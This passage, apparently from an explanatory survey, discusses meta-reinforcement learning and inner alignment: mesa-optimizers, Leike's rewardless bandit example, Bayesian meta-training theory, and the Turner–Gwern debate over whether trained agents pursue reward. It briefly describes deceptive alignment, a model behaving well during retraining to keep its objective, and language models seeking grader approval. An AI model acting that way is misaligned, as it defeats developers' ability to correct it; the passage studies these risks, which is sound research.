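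Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in a similar network. Certain parts of the hidden state hold candidate paths on a map of the level. The network extends these paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Obstacles produce negative activation, which spreads back along a path and erases it. When two paths compete, the stronger one suppresses the other. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded that their work answers "in the affirmative" the question of whether agentic mesa-optimizers exist.

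They also found a difference between the learned values and the training reward. Each step carries a penalty of 0.1 in training, but the activations that hold the paths do not reflect path length. The network usually takes the shorter route because a shorter path connects to its target sooner and wins the competition. The researchers exploited this to make it take the longer of two routes. They called the difference benign, but it complicates their conclusion because a mesa-optimizer in the strict sense represents its objective explicitly. The network's preference for short routes is instead a side effect of how the search runs.

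So training on reward can produce planning in a network that nobody designed to plan. Whether learning to learn leads to planning is a separate question, because a Sokoban player sees the whole board and has no hidden task to discover during a level. The architecture also suits the game, since its hidden state has the same grid layout as the board. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in another game and another architecture too, but they left open whether a generic agent in a generic environment would learn to plan.

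### Searching and controlling

The strict definition of a mesa-optimizer requires search, but a system can pursue a goal without searching. Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* distinguishes selection, which considers many possibilities and picks one, from control, which acts on the world as it goes and cannot take its actions back. A thermostat only controls, and a guided missile can do the same if it tracks its target with a simple model of the world and calculates its course from a formula instead of searching. A chess program does both, because it examines many possible moves before making a move it cannot take back.

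The inner learner in a bandit or in the Harlow task could be just a controller. A rule such as "choose the image that was rewarded last time" improves behavior within a trial without comparing plans. In Hubinger and colleagues' terms, a network that follows such a rule has a behavioral objective but no mesa-objective. Networks that search seem more worrying because they could, in principle, model the training process and plan around it. But a learned reinforcement learning procedure can adapt to unfamiliar situations and produce new behavior, which a thermostat cannot do, so ruling out search would not settle the safety question.

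It may seem strange that training would build a second learner at all. Safety researchers who discussed the 2018 result offered several explanations:

- The outer learner may change the weights too slowly, or at a rate that does not suit the current task.
- It can learn from an action only after the agent has taken it and the reward has arrived. If acting well requires learning before the next weight update, the network has to do that learning itself.
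- Weight updates move in small steps, whereas a network's activations can record something like "arm 2 has paid three times out of four" immediately.
- A learner specialized for one family of tasks can be far more efficient than a general one.
- Rewards may be so rare that the network does better with an internal reward of its own, which gives faster feedback.

Only the last explanation gives the inner learner a separate objective. In the others, the inner learner appears because it is better at earning the reward already used in training. These other explanations also fit the RL² experiments well, since most of those experiments supplied frequent reward and the network received it directly as input.

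### Leike's definition of inner misalignment

In *What is inner alignment?*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike describes a clearer case of a separate objective by withholding reward from the network. He starts from RL² and assumes that rewards are available only in training. The outer learner still scores whole trials by their reward, but the network receives only observations. Leike calls this "rewardless meta-RL".

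The network still has to improve from one episode to the next, so it must learn which observations are associated with reward. To do well, it must learn some representation of the reward function, usually an implicit one that researchers cannot easily find or inspect. Leike then defines a network as inner misaligned if, on the task it faces at test time, its implicit reward function does not match the one its designers want. He calls this definition "almost formal". The implicit reward function is the informal part, because he gives no procedure for reading it out of a network.

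Leike's main example is a bandit whose arms return an observation o instead of a reward. The hidden reward is r = f(o), where f is the same in every trial. Leike lets o be a list of numbers, but a single number is enough to show the problem. Suppose f(o) = o up to o = 3, and f(o) = 6 − o above that, so the reward rises and then falls. In training, o always lies between 0 and 3, so a network that has learned the estimate f̂(o) = o predicts the reward exactly in every trial.

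| Situation | Arm | Observation o | True reward f(o) | Learned estimate f̂(o) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Training | B | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Test | A | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Test | B | 5 | 1 | 5 |

If the network gets ten pulls in the test bandit, it tries each arm once, compares the results and pulls arm B for the remaining eight. Its true reward is 2 + 1 + 8 × 1 = 11, whereas pulling arm A for those eight would have earned 2 + 1 + 8 × 2 = 19. The network estimates its reward as 2 + 5 + 8 × 5 = 47. It explored, remembered and committed to an arm just as it did in training, and nothing it observes during the trial can correct the mistake.

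One could describe this network as having the wrong goal, or as having the right goal and a false belief about which observations indicate reward. The network makes the same pulls either way, and Leike's definition covers both descriptions. His real-world example is a maze agent that learned to seek yellow things instead of gems. He grants that it may be unreasonable to expect a network to guess how its designers want it to generalize, but for him the problem is that the network competently optimizes for the wrong thing.

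Standard RL² also gives the network the reward. In the test bandit, the network would see a reward of 2 from arm A and 1 from arm B, so it could choose correctly without knowing f. Leike's argument therefore does not show that the original RL² networks had a wrong objective. However, supplying the reward does not guarantee the right objective. If the network also sees o, which agrees with the reward in every training trial, it can score just as well in training by relying on o alone as by relying on the reward.

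The rewardless case is also closer to how people use many AI systems. A language model that infers a task from a few examples in its prompt usually gets no score for its answer. Leike imagines a model trained to play new board games from written rules. If players describe a game in an unfamiliar way, the model may misunderstand how to win and then plan well toward the wrong result. The model's own behavior could even lead to unfamiliar descriptions, for instance if its rude language drives away some players and those who remain prefer different games.

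Leike thinks simple techniques can deal with the problem. If developers have a reward function they trust on the new tasks, they can retrain the network on those tasks. They would need to notice when the tasks have changed, evaluate the network's behavior reliably and, where mistakes could do serious harm, prevent it from taking unsafe actions until it is retrained. Developers must do most of this anyway to specify a good training objective. In the bandit, retraining on observations above 3 would fix f̂. Retraining is less reliable for a model that understands it is in training, because the model could behave as its developers want during retraining to keep its objective. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a set of lecture notes, calls this deceptive alignment. Leike's bandit would not produce it, because the network there has no information about the process that trains it.

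## The view that there is one policy and one objective

One can also describe a network that adapts during a trial as a single policy, produced by training, whose actions depend on what it has observed. This description does not require a second learner, and the only objective in it is the one that training optimized. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, defended this view in a 2020 reply to the forum post that called the 2018 prefrontal cortex result mesa-optimization.

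### Adaptation as ordinary conditioning

Shah started from the basic theoretical fact that any good policy has to use its history when the task is hidden. Reinforcement learning tends to find good policies, so a network trained on bandits should try the arms and then stay with the best one. Shah compared this to a network that plays Pong and moves the paddle based on where the ball is. He thought the bandit result sounded more remarkable only because researchers had long studied bandits and called the methods for solving them "learning algorithms".

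He then asked what people meant by the likelihood of mesa-optimization. If they meant the chance that a network's weights encode a search algorithm, he thought the 2018 result was almost no evidence, because a network can behave well without searching. If they meant the chance that a trained policy adapts without weight updates, he could not imagine an intelligent system trained by reinforcement learning that didn't. He did not deny that this adaptation happens in the network's activations, and was happy to call it either conditioning on observations or a separate learning algorithm.

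The post's author found it odd that experienced researchers would be surprised by something so basic, and noted that Duan and colleagues had described their own results in similar terms. This doesn't answer Shah's point about search. But Shah's argument assumes that training finds a near-optimal policy, and fewer than half of the runs on the Harlow task did. Researchers therefore learned something from the experiments about what training could achieve at the time, even if theory already implied what a good policy would look like.

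Evan Hubinger, first author on *Risks from Learned Optimization*, agreed with much of this. He said that the 2018 result was not new and was not really evidence of mesa-optimization, since it did not concern the network's internal structure. He considered RL² a better example, though his paper took no position on whether any existing system was a mesa-optimizer. He still expected mesa-optimizers, and thought that even training a model to predict text met all the conditions for producing them.

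### What counts as learning

Some of the disagreement was about the word "learning". Hubinger had proposed the timing explanation mentioned earlier, in which the network has to learn for itself because weight updates come only after it has acted. Vladimir Mikulik, a co-author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, was not convinced. He argued that an outer learner could update the weights after every step, so it would have the same information before the next action as the network's memory does. Any advantage purely from timing would then have to arise within a single step's computation, which he would not call learning. He preferred the explanation that a network can keep a running tally of each arm's results more easily in its activations than in its weights.

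Mikulik asked the others to stop using the word, or reserve it for updating a model's weights through optimization. Some tasks need policies that respond to what they observe, and he expected this responsiveness to become "very sophisticated indeed" in more capable systems. It need not resemble how a reinforcement learning agent learns.

Hubinger accepted this and said he had been vague on purpose, because his argument applied to any kind of responsiveness. He gave the example of a language model, which has to work out from a prompt what the writer is trying to do. Mikulik agreed that this was learning in the everyday sense, but replied that a task can require such learning without requiring an inner reinforcement learning algorithm. He later wrote that it had been a mistake to call the main idea of their paper "mesa-optimisation", and that he would now choose something like "learned goal-directedness".

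### The Bayesian theory of meta-training

The mathematical case for a single policy comes from Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, the analysis that Sharkey used in his argument about planning. They start from the expected loss over all tasks. With M for the task, as before, it is

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell]=\sum_{M}P(M)\left[\sum_{\tau}P^{\pi}(\tau\mid M)\,\ell(\pi;\tau)\right]$$

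- P(M) is the probability of drawing task M, so the outer sum averages over the task distribution.
- τ is the full record of one trial, and P^π(τ | M) is the probability of that record when policy π acts in task M.
- ℓ(π; τ) is the loss, which measures how badly the policy did in that trial. For a network trained on reward, it is the total reward with a minus sign.

Bayesian decision theory uses the same formula for choosing under uncertainty. Meta-training approximates it by sampling many tasks, running a trial on each, and averaging the losses.

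The network never receives the task M as an input, so its output after a history h must be the same in every training trial that begins with h, even though the tasks differ. The share of these trials that come from task M is P(M | h), which is the belief that Bayes' rule gives. The output with the lowest average loss is therefore the best response to that belief. Nobody has to program the rule, because sampling the tasks produces the right proportions. The results of the network's actions are evidence about the task, but the actions themselves are not, because the network chose them without knowing M.

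What the best response is depends on the loss. Suppose the network trains to predict the optimal action, which requires researchers to know that action for each training task. The ideal network then gives action a the probability

$$\pi^*(a\mid h)=\sum_{M}P(M\mid h)\,\pi_M(a\mid h)$$

where π_M is the optimal policy for someone who knows the task is M. If the network is 80% sure that an action is the best one, it takes that action 80% of the time. This is Thompson sampling, and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer described earlier trains toward the same kind of solution.

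If the network instead trains to maximize return, the ideal policy always takes an action with the highest value of

$$Q(a\mid h)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{T}r_k\;\middle|\;h,a\right]$$

Here t is the current step, T is the last step of the trial and r_k is the reward at step k. The expectation averages over the tasks that are still possible and assumes the policy acts as well as it can on every later step, so it includes the benefit of any information the action reveals. Sharkey's recipe for planning leaves this benefit out, which is why it skips the informative arm in the eleven-armed bandit.

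Ortega and colleagues point out that training a network to maximize return is much harder, because the optimal actions are not available in advance. The network has to improve its policy while gathering the data that show which actions are good.

In both cases the objective appears only in the loss. During a trial the network's beliefs change, and its actions change with them, but the standard for a good action stays the same. So if training reaches the ideal solution, the theory doesn't require a second objective.

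### A bandit with two tasks

Suppose a bandit has two arms, A and B, and two equally likely tasks. In one task, A is the good arm and pays 1 with probability 0.8, while B pays 1 with probability 0.2. In the other task the arms are swapped. If the first pull is on A and it wins, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(A\text{ is good}\mid\text{win on }A)=\frac{0.5\times0.8}{0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.2}=0.8$$

A second win on A raises the probability that A is the good arm to 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04) = 16/17, or about 0.94. A loss on B is as strong evidence for A as a win on A, since both are four times as likely when A is the good arm as when B is.

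An explicit learner for this bandit needs only one number, a score that starts at zero. It adds 1 after a win on A or a loss on B, and subtracts 1 after a loss on A or a win on B. It pulls A when the score is positive and B when it is negative, and at zero either arm will do. If the score is d, the belief that A is good is 4^d/(4^d + 1). For a trial of three pulls that starts with A, these are all the situations in which the learner might have to choose:

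| History | Score | Belief that A is good | Expected reward from A | Expected reward from B | Best pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Either |
| A won | 1 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.32 | A |
| A lost | −1 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.68 | B |
| A won, A won | 2 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.24 | A |
| A won, A lost | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Either |
| A lost, B won | −2 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.76 | B |
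| A lost, B lost | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Either |

The best pull here is always the one with the higher expected reward, because both arms are equally informative and exploring adds nothing. A network trained to predict the optimal action would instead pull A only 80% of the time after one win on A. Its expected reward on the next pull would be 0.8 × 0.68 + 0.2 × 0.32 = 0.608, compared with 0.68 for always pulling A.

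Keeping only the first and last columns, and choosing an arm wherever either will do, leaves a lookup table with no score, beliefs or updates. If the explicit learner breaks ties the same way, it and the table pull the same arm after every history and earn the same expected reward, 1.86 over three pulls. An observer who sees only the pulls can't tell which one is running. This illustrates Shah's point, since "it learns which arm is good" and "its action depends on its history" describe the same behavior.

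For trials of 20 pulls, a table covering every possible sequence of pulls and results would need about 366 billion rows, while the score takes only 39 values. The score can be this compact because many histories call for the same choice. Ortega and colleagues note that without such overlaps, the number of cases a network has to learn can grow exponentially with the length of the trial. Limited size therefore favors networks that compute something like the score. But the loss doesn't require the most compact version, and training runs that start from different random weights can produce different versions.

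### What the theory leaves open

The theory explains much of the behavior described in earlier sections, including why networks trained on linked arms did worse on independent ones. It also predicts behavior well on small problems. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang et al., 2020) found that trained networks behaved almost exactly like the ideal solution on a set of simple prediction and bandit tasks.

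But these results concern the minimum of the loss, and Ortega and colleagues say that assuming training reaches that minimum is a very strong assumption. Whether it does depends on the network's architecture and memory, the training algorithm and the tasks. Mikulik and colleagues likewise limit their conclusion to cases where the network can represent an optimal policy and training converges to one.

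Even a perfect training score doesn't determine which network training has found. In the 2020 discussion, one commenter suggested that the 2018 network might just be following a simple rule, such as mostly choosing the image that had recently given the most reward. Another replied with the Bayesian theory, which implies that an ideal network keeps track of everything relevant to its beliefs. In the two-task bandit, both can be right. In trials of three pulls, the rule "repeat a pull that won, and switch after a loss" agrees with the table in every row where the choice matters, so it earns the same 1.86. The rule needs no memory, because RL² feeds the network its last action and reward.

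The policies can differ on a fourth pull. After two wins and then a loss on A, the score is 1 and the explicit learner stays with A. The simple rule switches to B, where the expected reward is 0.32 instead of 0.68. Over 20 pulls, the explicit learner earns about 15.2 on average and the simple rule 13.4. The lookup table has no entry for a fourth pull. If every training trial has three pulls, all three policies have the same loss, and which one the network resembles depends on its architecture and on how training happens to go.

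Tasks outside the distribution cause a different problem, because an ideal policy treats its task distribution as the complete list of possibilities. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues, 2022) describes such agents as acting in new situations as if the uncertainty were known. Suppose the explicit learner, which breaks ties in favor of A, meets a new bandit where A pays with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.9. In a long enough trial, it has a 36% chance of settling permanently on A, the worse arm. By then it would be almost certain that B pays with probability only 0.2, because it considers only the two tasks in its distribution.

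In that example the policy has wrong beliefs, but nothing suggests that its goal is wrong. The formula doesn't specify the policy's goal either. In Leike's bandit, the true reward function and the network's estimate of it agree on every observation in training, so the loss is the same whichever one the network acts on. The theory identifies the meta-training objective, but it doesn't determine the behavioral objective where training didn't test it.

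Designers may not know which tasks a network has trained on. Ortega and colleagues show that meta-learning can arise from a single long stream of data. A network with finite memory must eventually return to an earlier memory state, and it can do so repeatedly. Each return works like the start of a new trial, with the environment's hidden state at that moment as the task. The network then learns to adapt across tasks that nobody chose, which Ortega and colleagues warn could lead to undesirable properties.

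### The holders' reply

Shah answered that none of this is specific to networks that learn within a trial, because any trained network can fail to generalize as its designers want, even a small one that does no search or adaptation. He endorsed an example in which such a network, trained in a game with chests and keys, learned to go to the nearest key, as if collecting keys were its goal. He thought it very unlikely that most powerful AI systems would be optimizers in the strict sense, but he expected some of them to pursue the wrong objective competently. He objected to treating mesa-optimizers as a separate problem from competent pursuit of the wrong objective.

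The view that training had one objective is compatible with a policy that pursues something else afterward. For instance, an agent that has learned to follow an expert may keep following when the expert leads it away from reward. If the policy's behavior comes from the experience it trained on, researchers can look for a remedy by changing that experience. Grau-Moya and colleagues did this to make agents sensitive to risk and to gaps in their own knowledge. To make an agent sensitive to those gaps, they trained it together with an ensemble of models, which tend to disagree in unfamiliar situations, so that the agent could learn to treat their disagreement as a warning.

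This remedy works only for situations that designers think to include, and here it matters how general the adaptation is. Another participant in the 2020 discussion gave the example of a system that predicts the weather. If rain always lasts two days, the system needs only a fixed rule. If longer rainy spells are more likely to continue, its predictions improve as it sees more rainy days, which already looks a little like learning. If the patterns keep changing, a good predictor has to adapt to so many of them that it begins to resemble a general learning algorithm. There is no clear point at which a second learner appears.

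A system near the simple end can only identify which familiar task it is facing. A system near the other end might pick up abilities during a trial that its designers never trained or tested, which would give it more ways to pursue a wrong objective competently. Shah found this reasonable. The network in the two-task bandit is at the simple end, and a wrong objective could only make it pull the wrong arm.

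## The dispute over whether the inner learner pursues reward

An RL² network receives its reward as an input at every step, so it could come to pursue the reward reading. AI safety researchers disagree about whether training on reward tends to produce agents that pursue reward. Most of their debate is about agents in general, and meta-learning entered it as a counterexample.

Some of the confusion comes from the phrase "RL agent". In a comment on Evan Hubinger's *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* (2019), Wei Dai pointed out that it can mean either an agent trained by reinforcement learning or an agent that acts to maximize the reward it expects to receive. Dai suggested calling the first an "RL-trained agent" and the second a "reward-maximizer". AIXI, a mathematical idealization of a perfect agent, is a reward-maximizer by definition, but a trained network is one only if training makes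 it one. Hubinger agreed that reinforcement learning does not guarantee an agent that tries to maximize its reward. Dai added that an agent seems less likely to become a reward-maximizer if it cannot observe its step rewards during training. RL² receives its rewards as input, so by that standard it is one of the likelier cases.

### Turner's thesis

Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) is the best-known argument against expecting agents to maximize reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. Because this definition is about choices, it can apply to an agent that doesn't explicitly represent reward.

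Turner starts from what reward does during training. In REINFORCE, a simple policy gradient method, the change in the weights after an action is

$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,(G-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid h)$$

Here α is the learning rate, G is the return that followed action a, b is a baseline such as the average return, and h is the history so far. The last factor is the direction of weight change that makes the action more likely. The return only scales the step. A return above the baseline makes the action more likely in similar situations, and a return below it makes the action less likely. Nothing in the formula puts a representation of reward into the network. In Turner's account, reward strengthens the computations that led to it, which may have been about something other than reward.

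He gives the example of a person who trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. The computations active at those moments recognize trash and pick it up, so training strengthens them. Suppose the AI later learns that the button changes its weights. Pressing the button would make the AI more likely to press it again, but training has not strengthened any computation that aims at button presses, so the AI has no apparent reason to press it. It may even have a reason to avoid the button, because an AI that already steers toward a clean room can predict that it would put away less trash once it had trained itself to press buttons.

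One objection is that training selects for high reward. Turner replies that it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the object that earns reward is the only red one around, training also selects for reaching red objects, much as in the mazes with red doors. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing people who try to maximize it. His argument refutes the claim that selection for reward must produce a reward optimizer, but it doesn't show that a reward optimizer is unlikely, because reward is still one of the goals that training favors equally.

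Convergence theorems guarantee, for some algorithms, a policy that is optimal for the reward function, but only if the agent explores thoroughly enough, so they don't settle the dispute either. A real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. Turner compares an agent that hasn't explored thoroughly to a person who has never tried a very rewarding drug, and whose learning doesn't lead them to travel across the world to get it.

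### When training would favor reward itself

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, disagreed in the comments on *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argued that once a system understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to lead to reward will tend to outperform trying to complete the task. Gradient descent should therefore select the reward-seeking policy over time. Incomplete exploration would prevent this only if reward and task completion matched perfectly in practice, which he considered an extremely strong condition.

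Steve Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, thought the order of events could matter. If reward and task completion match in the first examples an agent sees, the agent may come to value the task, the reward or both. If it mostly values the task and is by then capable enough, it may avoid situations that would teach it to prefer reward. Byrnes would have softened Turner's claim from "won't" to "won't necessarily" try to maximize reward. Lukas Finnveden replied that this argument works less well if reward and task completion always differ slightly. For example, an AI trained on human ratings can almost always score slightly higher by working out what the rater will like.

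Christiano's argument depends on training cases in which pursuing reward scores better than pursuing the task. The bandits and mazes used for RL² include no such cases, so the outer learner does not favor a network that seeks high reward readings over one that uses those readings as evidence about the task.

### The restriction to model-free methods

In September 2023, Turner added a note restricting the post to "the model-free policy gradient setting", which includes REINFORCE and a later, widely used relative, PPO. Model-free methods adjust behavior using the rewards that follow actions, without predicting what an action will do, whereas model-based methods choose actions by predicting their consequences. Turner accepted that a program optimizes reward if most of its power comes from searching through possible futures and scoring them with an explicit reward function.

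Turner still thought that the lesson extended beyond model-free methods, and argued about this with Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI. One of their examples was AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, which searches through possible moves and uses a neural network to evaluate positions. Turner denied that the whole system optimizes reward, because the network's evaluations might track something that accompanied reward in training, such as capturing pieces. Gwern answered that a deeper search replaces these estimates with actual wins and losses, which removes their errors. He pointed out that Go programs using this kind of search gave up territory when they were ahead, because the margin of victory didn't count. This is good evidence that the search corrects for cruder goals. But programmers built that search and specified what counts as a win, so we can learn little from it about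 what a network learns to pursue by itself.

### Gwern's reply from meta-learning

Gwern's main reply was that the thesis fails even with this restriction. A model-free outer learner can train a network whose inner learner is model-based and pursues reward. The outer learner only has to adjust weights, which requires no concept of an environment or a reward. So even if an algorithm does not itself optimize reward, the systems it trains may. Gwern also argued that the comparison with evolution counts against the thesis, because evolution cannot plan but produced people who plan their moves to win at Go.

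Gwern illustrated this with two networks trained by the same method on a choice between two arms. The first takes no input and has no memory. The left arm gives reward, so training makes the network pull left. If someone then freezes the weights and swaps the rewards, the network keeps pulling left indefinitely. If training resumes, the outer learner has to undo the old preference slowly, and has to do so again after each further swap. Gwern granted that reward is not the optimization target of this network.

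The second network is recurrent, receives its past rewards as input and was trained on tasks that include swaps. After a swap, it pulls the old arm a few times, gets no reward and then abruptly changes arms, while its weights stay frozen. Gwern attributed this to a learned Bayesian model of the environment. Because swaps are rare, the network needs several failures in a row before it has enough evidence to change arms.

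Suppose the good arm pays 1 with probability 0.8 and the other pays 1 with probability 0.2, as in the two-task bandit above. There is a 1% chance that someone has swapped the payoffs just before a series of pulls. The old arm then fails with probability 0.8 if there was a swap and 0.2 if there was not, so each failure is four times likelier after a swap. After n failures in a row, Bayes' rule gives

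$$P(\text{swap}\mid n\text{ failures})=\frac{0.01\times4^n}{0.01\times4^n+0.99}$$

| Failures in a row | Belief in a swap | Expected reward, old arm | Expected reward, other arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 4% | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 14% | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 39% | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 72% | 0.37 | 0.63 |

An ideal network stays with the old arm through three failures and switches after the fourth. In the 100 pulls after a swap, the memoryless network collects 20 rewards on average. The recurrent network pulls the wrong arm about seven times and collects about 76.

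Gwern's example is a good objection to the idea that a model-free method can only train fixed habits, but it is weaker evidence for a model-based learner inside the network. The network can make the same first change by keeping a running score, like the one in the two-task bandit, and moving to the other arm once failures outnumber wins by four. Gwern noted that a short rule based on past rewards could replace the recurrent network and save much computation. A system running such a rule changes arms just as abruptly without planning, so the change doesn't show whether a network plans, though the Sokoban work found that some trained networks do.

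### Reward as evidence and reward as a goal

Gwern also mentioned a network with an extra input that indicates which arm gives reward. Such a network would learn to follow this input, and could switch arms after a swap without a single failure. It uses the input to find out which arm gives reward, so nobody would conclude that it values the input itself. It could be using its reward readings in the same way.

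In *Evidentialism about Reward*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026) develops this idea for human and animal minds. He holds that biological reward signals are evidence about a hidden quantity, which he calls basic value, and that the mind tries to obtain this quantity rather than the signal. He compares reward to vision, where signals from the retina update an estimate of how far away an object is. An artificially produced reward signal is then misleading evidence, like an optical illusion, and an agent that knows its source can discount it. In a forum comment under the name paul_dfr, he calls this the "evidential" interpretation of reward. On the "constitutive" interpretation, which he takes to be the textbook view, the signal itself is the thing to optimize.

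In a bandit, the two interpretations give two versions of the value Q(a | h) from the Bayesian theory, one that adds up the readings the network receives and one that adds up the payoffs the arms actually give. The reading always equals the payoff in training, so the two versions are equal for every history and action. The swap doesn't separate them either, because it changes which arm gives the payoff but the readings still match the payoffs. A network that follows either version changes arms after the fourth failure.

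Gwern and Turner are therefore partly arguing about different claims. If "reward" means the signal the arms return, the recurrent network does adjust its behavior to get more of it, and an outer learner with no representation of reward produced that behavior. Turner's definition also requires a preference for the signal over the task it stood for in training. The change of arms gives no evidence about whether the network has that preference.

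### What each side predicts if they come apart

Suppose someone rigs arm B so that it always gives a reading of 1 but pays nothing, while arm A still pays 1 with probability 0.8 and reports its payoffs correctly. The network has reliable information about the rigging. Over ten pulls, arm B's readings would total 10 and its payoff would be 0, while arm A would average 8 for both. A network that values the readings would pull B, and one that treats them as evidence of payoff would pull A.

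Turner's thesis predicts that the network will pull arm A, at least as its main tendency, though he allows that intelligent agents may also develop weaker values around reward. If Gwern is right that the inner learner optimizes for reward, and reward means the signal, the network should pull B. Gwern thinks whether this happens depends on the environment, the amount of computing power and how far training has converged. Christiano's argument also favors B if training included rigged arms and the outer learner scored the readings. If the outer learner scored the real payoffs instead, it would train the network to avoid rigged arms.

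If the network has no information about the rigging, the test no longer distinguishes the two. Readings were never wrong in training, so a network that treats them as evidence would conclude that B is an excellent arm and pull it too. That network would meet Turner's definition of a reward optimizer, because it reliably chooses reward without task completion, but it would only be mistaken about how good B is. This ambiguity also affects experiments that change the observed reward, such as the one Hubinger proposed in the post that Dai commented on. A network that ignores a false reading gives clearer evidence than one that follows it, as long as it still performs the original task well.

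The original bandit networks got information about payoffs only from the readings, so they had no chance to learn that the two could differ. It may therefore not make sense to ask which one they valued. A network that meets Dai's condition, access to the reward during training, can pursue the signal, but it can prefer the signal to the payoff only if it also has some way to tell them apart.

Language models are more likely to have a concept of reward, because they have read about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. Turner argued in 2022 that agents would develop other goals before they had any thoughts about reward that training could reinforce. He later gave up that argument for language models and now considers reward optimization more likely than he did, though he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking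 by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found that an OpenAI model's behavior increasingly followed its beliefs about what a grader rewards as reinforcement learning went on. Their measure does not distinguish valuing the grader's approval for its own sake from seeking it as a means to something else.

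## What the trained networks compute

The views described so far differ on what happens inside a network that adapts during a trial. The network could be updating beliefs by Bayes' rule, running a reinforcement learning rule, planning ahead, or following a shortcut that only resembles one of these. Researchers have investigated this by studying the network's choices, examining the contents of its memory, and editing its activations to see what changes.

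### The two-step task

Wang and colleagues based their test of planning, described earlier, on the two-step task from neuroscience. Option 1 leads to state X 75% of the time and to state Y otherwise, and option 2 does the reverse. One state gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, the other with probability 0.1. The better state changes from trial to trial, but the 75/25 split stays the same.

The usual analysis looks at how often the agent repeats its previous choice, depending on what happened last time:

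| Last transition | Last reward | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 1 | Repeats | Repeats |
| Rare | 1 | Repeats | Switches |
| Common | 0 | Switches | Switches |
| Rare | 0 | Switches | Repeats |

The network's choices followed the model-based column. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward input, performance fell to chance.

A network can produce this pattern without planning. Suppose option 2 has just led to X, a rare transition, and the network received a reward. Bayes' rule gives a 90% probability that X is the better state, so option 1 has an expected reward of 0.66 and option 2 has 0.34. A planner would calculate this and switch to option 1. But because the transition probabilities are the same in every trial, training can store the conclusion as a fixed rule: choose option 1 after a reward in X or a failure in Y, and option 2 otherwise. This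 rule produces the whole model-based column.

Wang and colleagues suspected a shortcut of this kind. They expected training on varied but structured tasks to produce procedures in "a grey area between model-free and model-based RL".

### Comparing networks with an ideal Bayesian learner

The Bayesian theory of meta-training also implies that an ideal learner needs to remember only a sufficient statistic, a summary of its history that keeps everything relevant to its beliefs. For a coin with an unknown bias, the numbers of heads and tails are enough. Mikulik and colleagues tested whether trained recurrent networks keep such a summary.

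The experiments used 14 tasks, chosen because their ideal solutions can be calculated. In ten of them, the network predicts the next item in a random sequence, such as a series of coin flips, without reward. The other four are two-armed bandits, where the network trains on reward. Each trial has 20 steps, and ten networks were trained on each task. The networks' behavior was almost ideal, but similar behavior can come from different computations.

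To compare the internal workings, Mikulik and colleagues treated both learners as state machines. A state machine has a memory state, a rule for updating it after each input, and a rule for turning it into an output. If one machine can simulate another, every state of the second has a counterpart in the first that leads to the same outputs. The test went as follows:

1. Feed both machines the same inputs and record their memory states.
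2. Train a small translator network to convert the first machine's states into the second's.
3. On new trials, measure how far the translated states are from the second machine's actual states.
4. Put the translated states into the second machine and measure how far its outputs are from the first machine's.
5. Repeat the test in the other direction.

When Mikulik and colleagues translated from the trained networks to the ideal learner, both differences were almost negligible. When they translated in the other direction, the outputs did not always match. They suspected that the networks store unnecessary information. The ideal learner is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, because both sequences have two heads and one tail. A trained network may be in a different state after each, since nothing in training requires it to discard the order, and a translator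 cannot map the ideal learner's single state to two different network states.

The comparison of states has a serious weakness. Untrained networks did not produce the right outputs, but in many cases their states matched the ideal learner's about as well as those of trained networks did. Mikulik and colleagues attributed the match to a "reservoir effect", in which a large recurrent network with random weights tends to enter a different state for each history, so a translator can recover the counts of heads and tails from that state. Similar states therefore show that the information is present, but not that training taught the network to extract it.

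The direction in which the trained networks succeeded is also the easier one. Imagine a lookup table with a separate entry for every possible history and the ideal output in each. The translator could convert each entry into counts, and the outputs would agree because the table already behaves ideally. The table would fail only in the other direction, where the trained networks also had trouble. A literal table is unlikely, since 20 coin flips have over a million possible sequences. Still, the results are better evidence that the networks act on the right beliefs than that they compute them the way an ideal learner does. (The failures in the harder direction may partly come from the method, which transferred only the main two to four dimensions of the network's memory and set the rest to average values.)

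### Two conditions that posterior samplers must meet

In October 2026, Chen and colleagues ran a stricter test on the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, which learns to predict optimal actions and in theory becomes a posterior sampler. They trained small Transformers on bandits with five independent arms, and on bandits with ten arms whose payoffs all depend on the same two hidden numbers. They checked two conditions that every posterior sampler must satisfy.

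The first is that contexts with the same sufficient statistic must produce the same action probabilities. If arm A won once and lost once, the order should not matter. Chen and colleagues sorted the pulls in each context from lowest reward to highest and checked whether the network's action probabilities changed. For arms with continuous payoffs, they also replaced each reward with the arm's average plus random noise that summed to zero over the arm's pulls.

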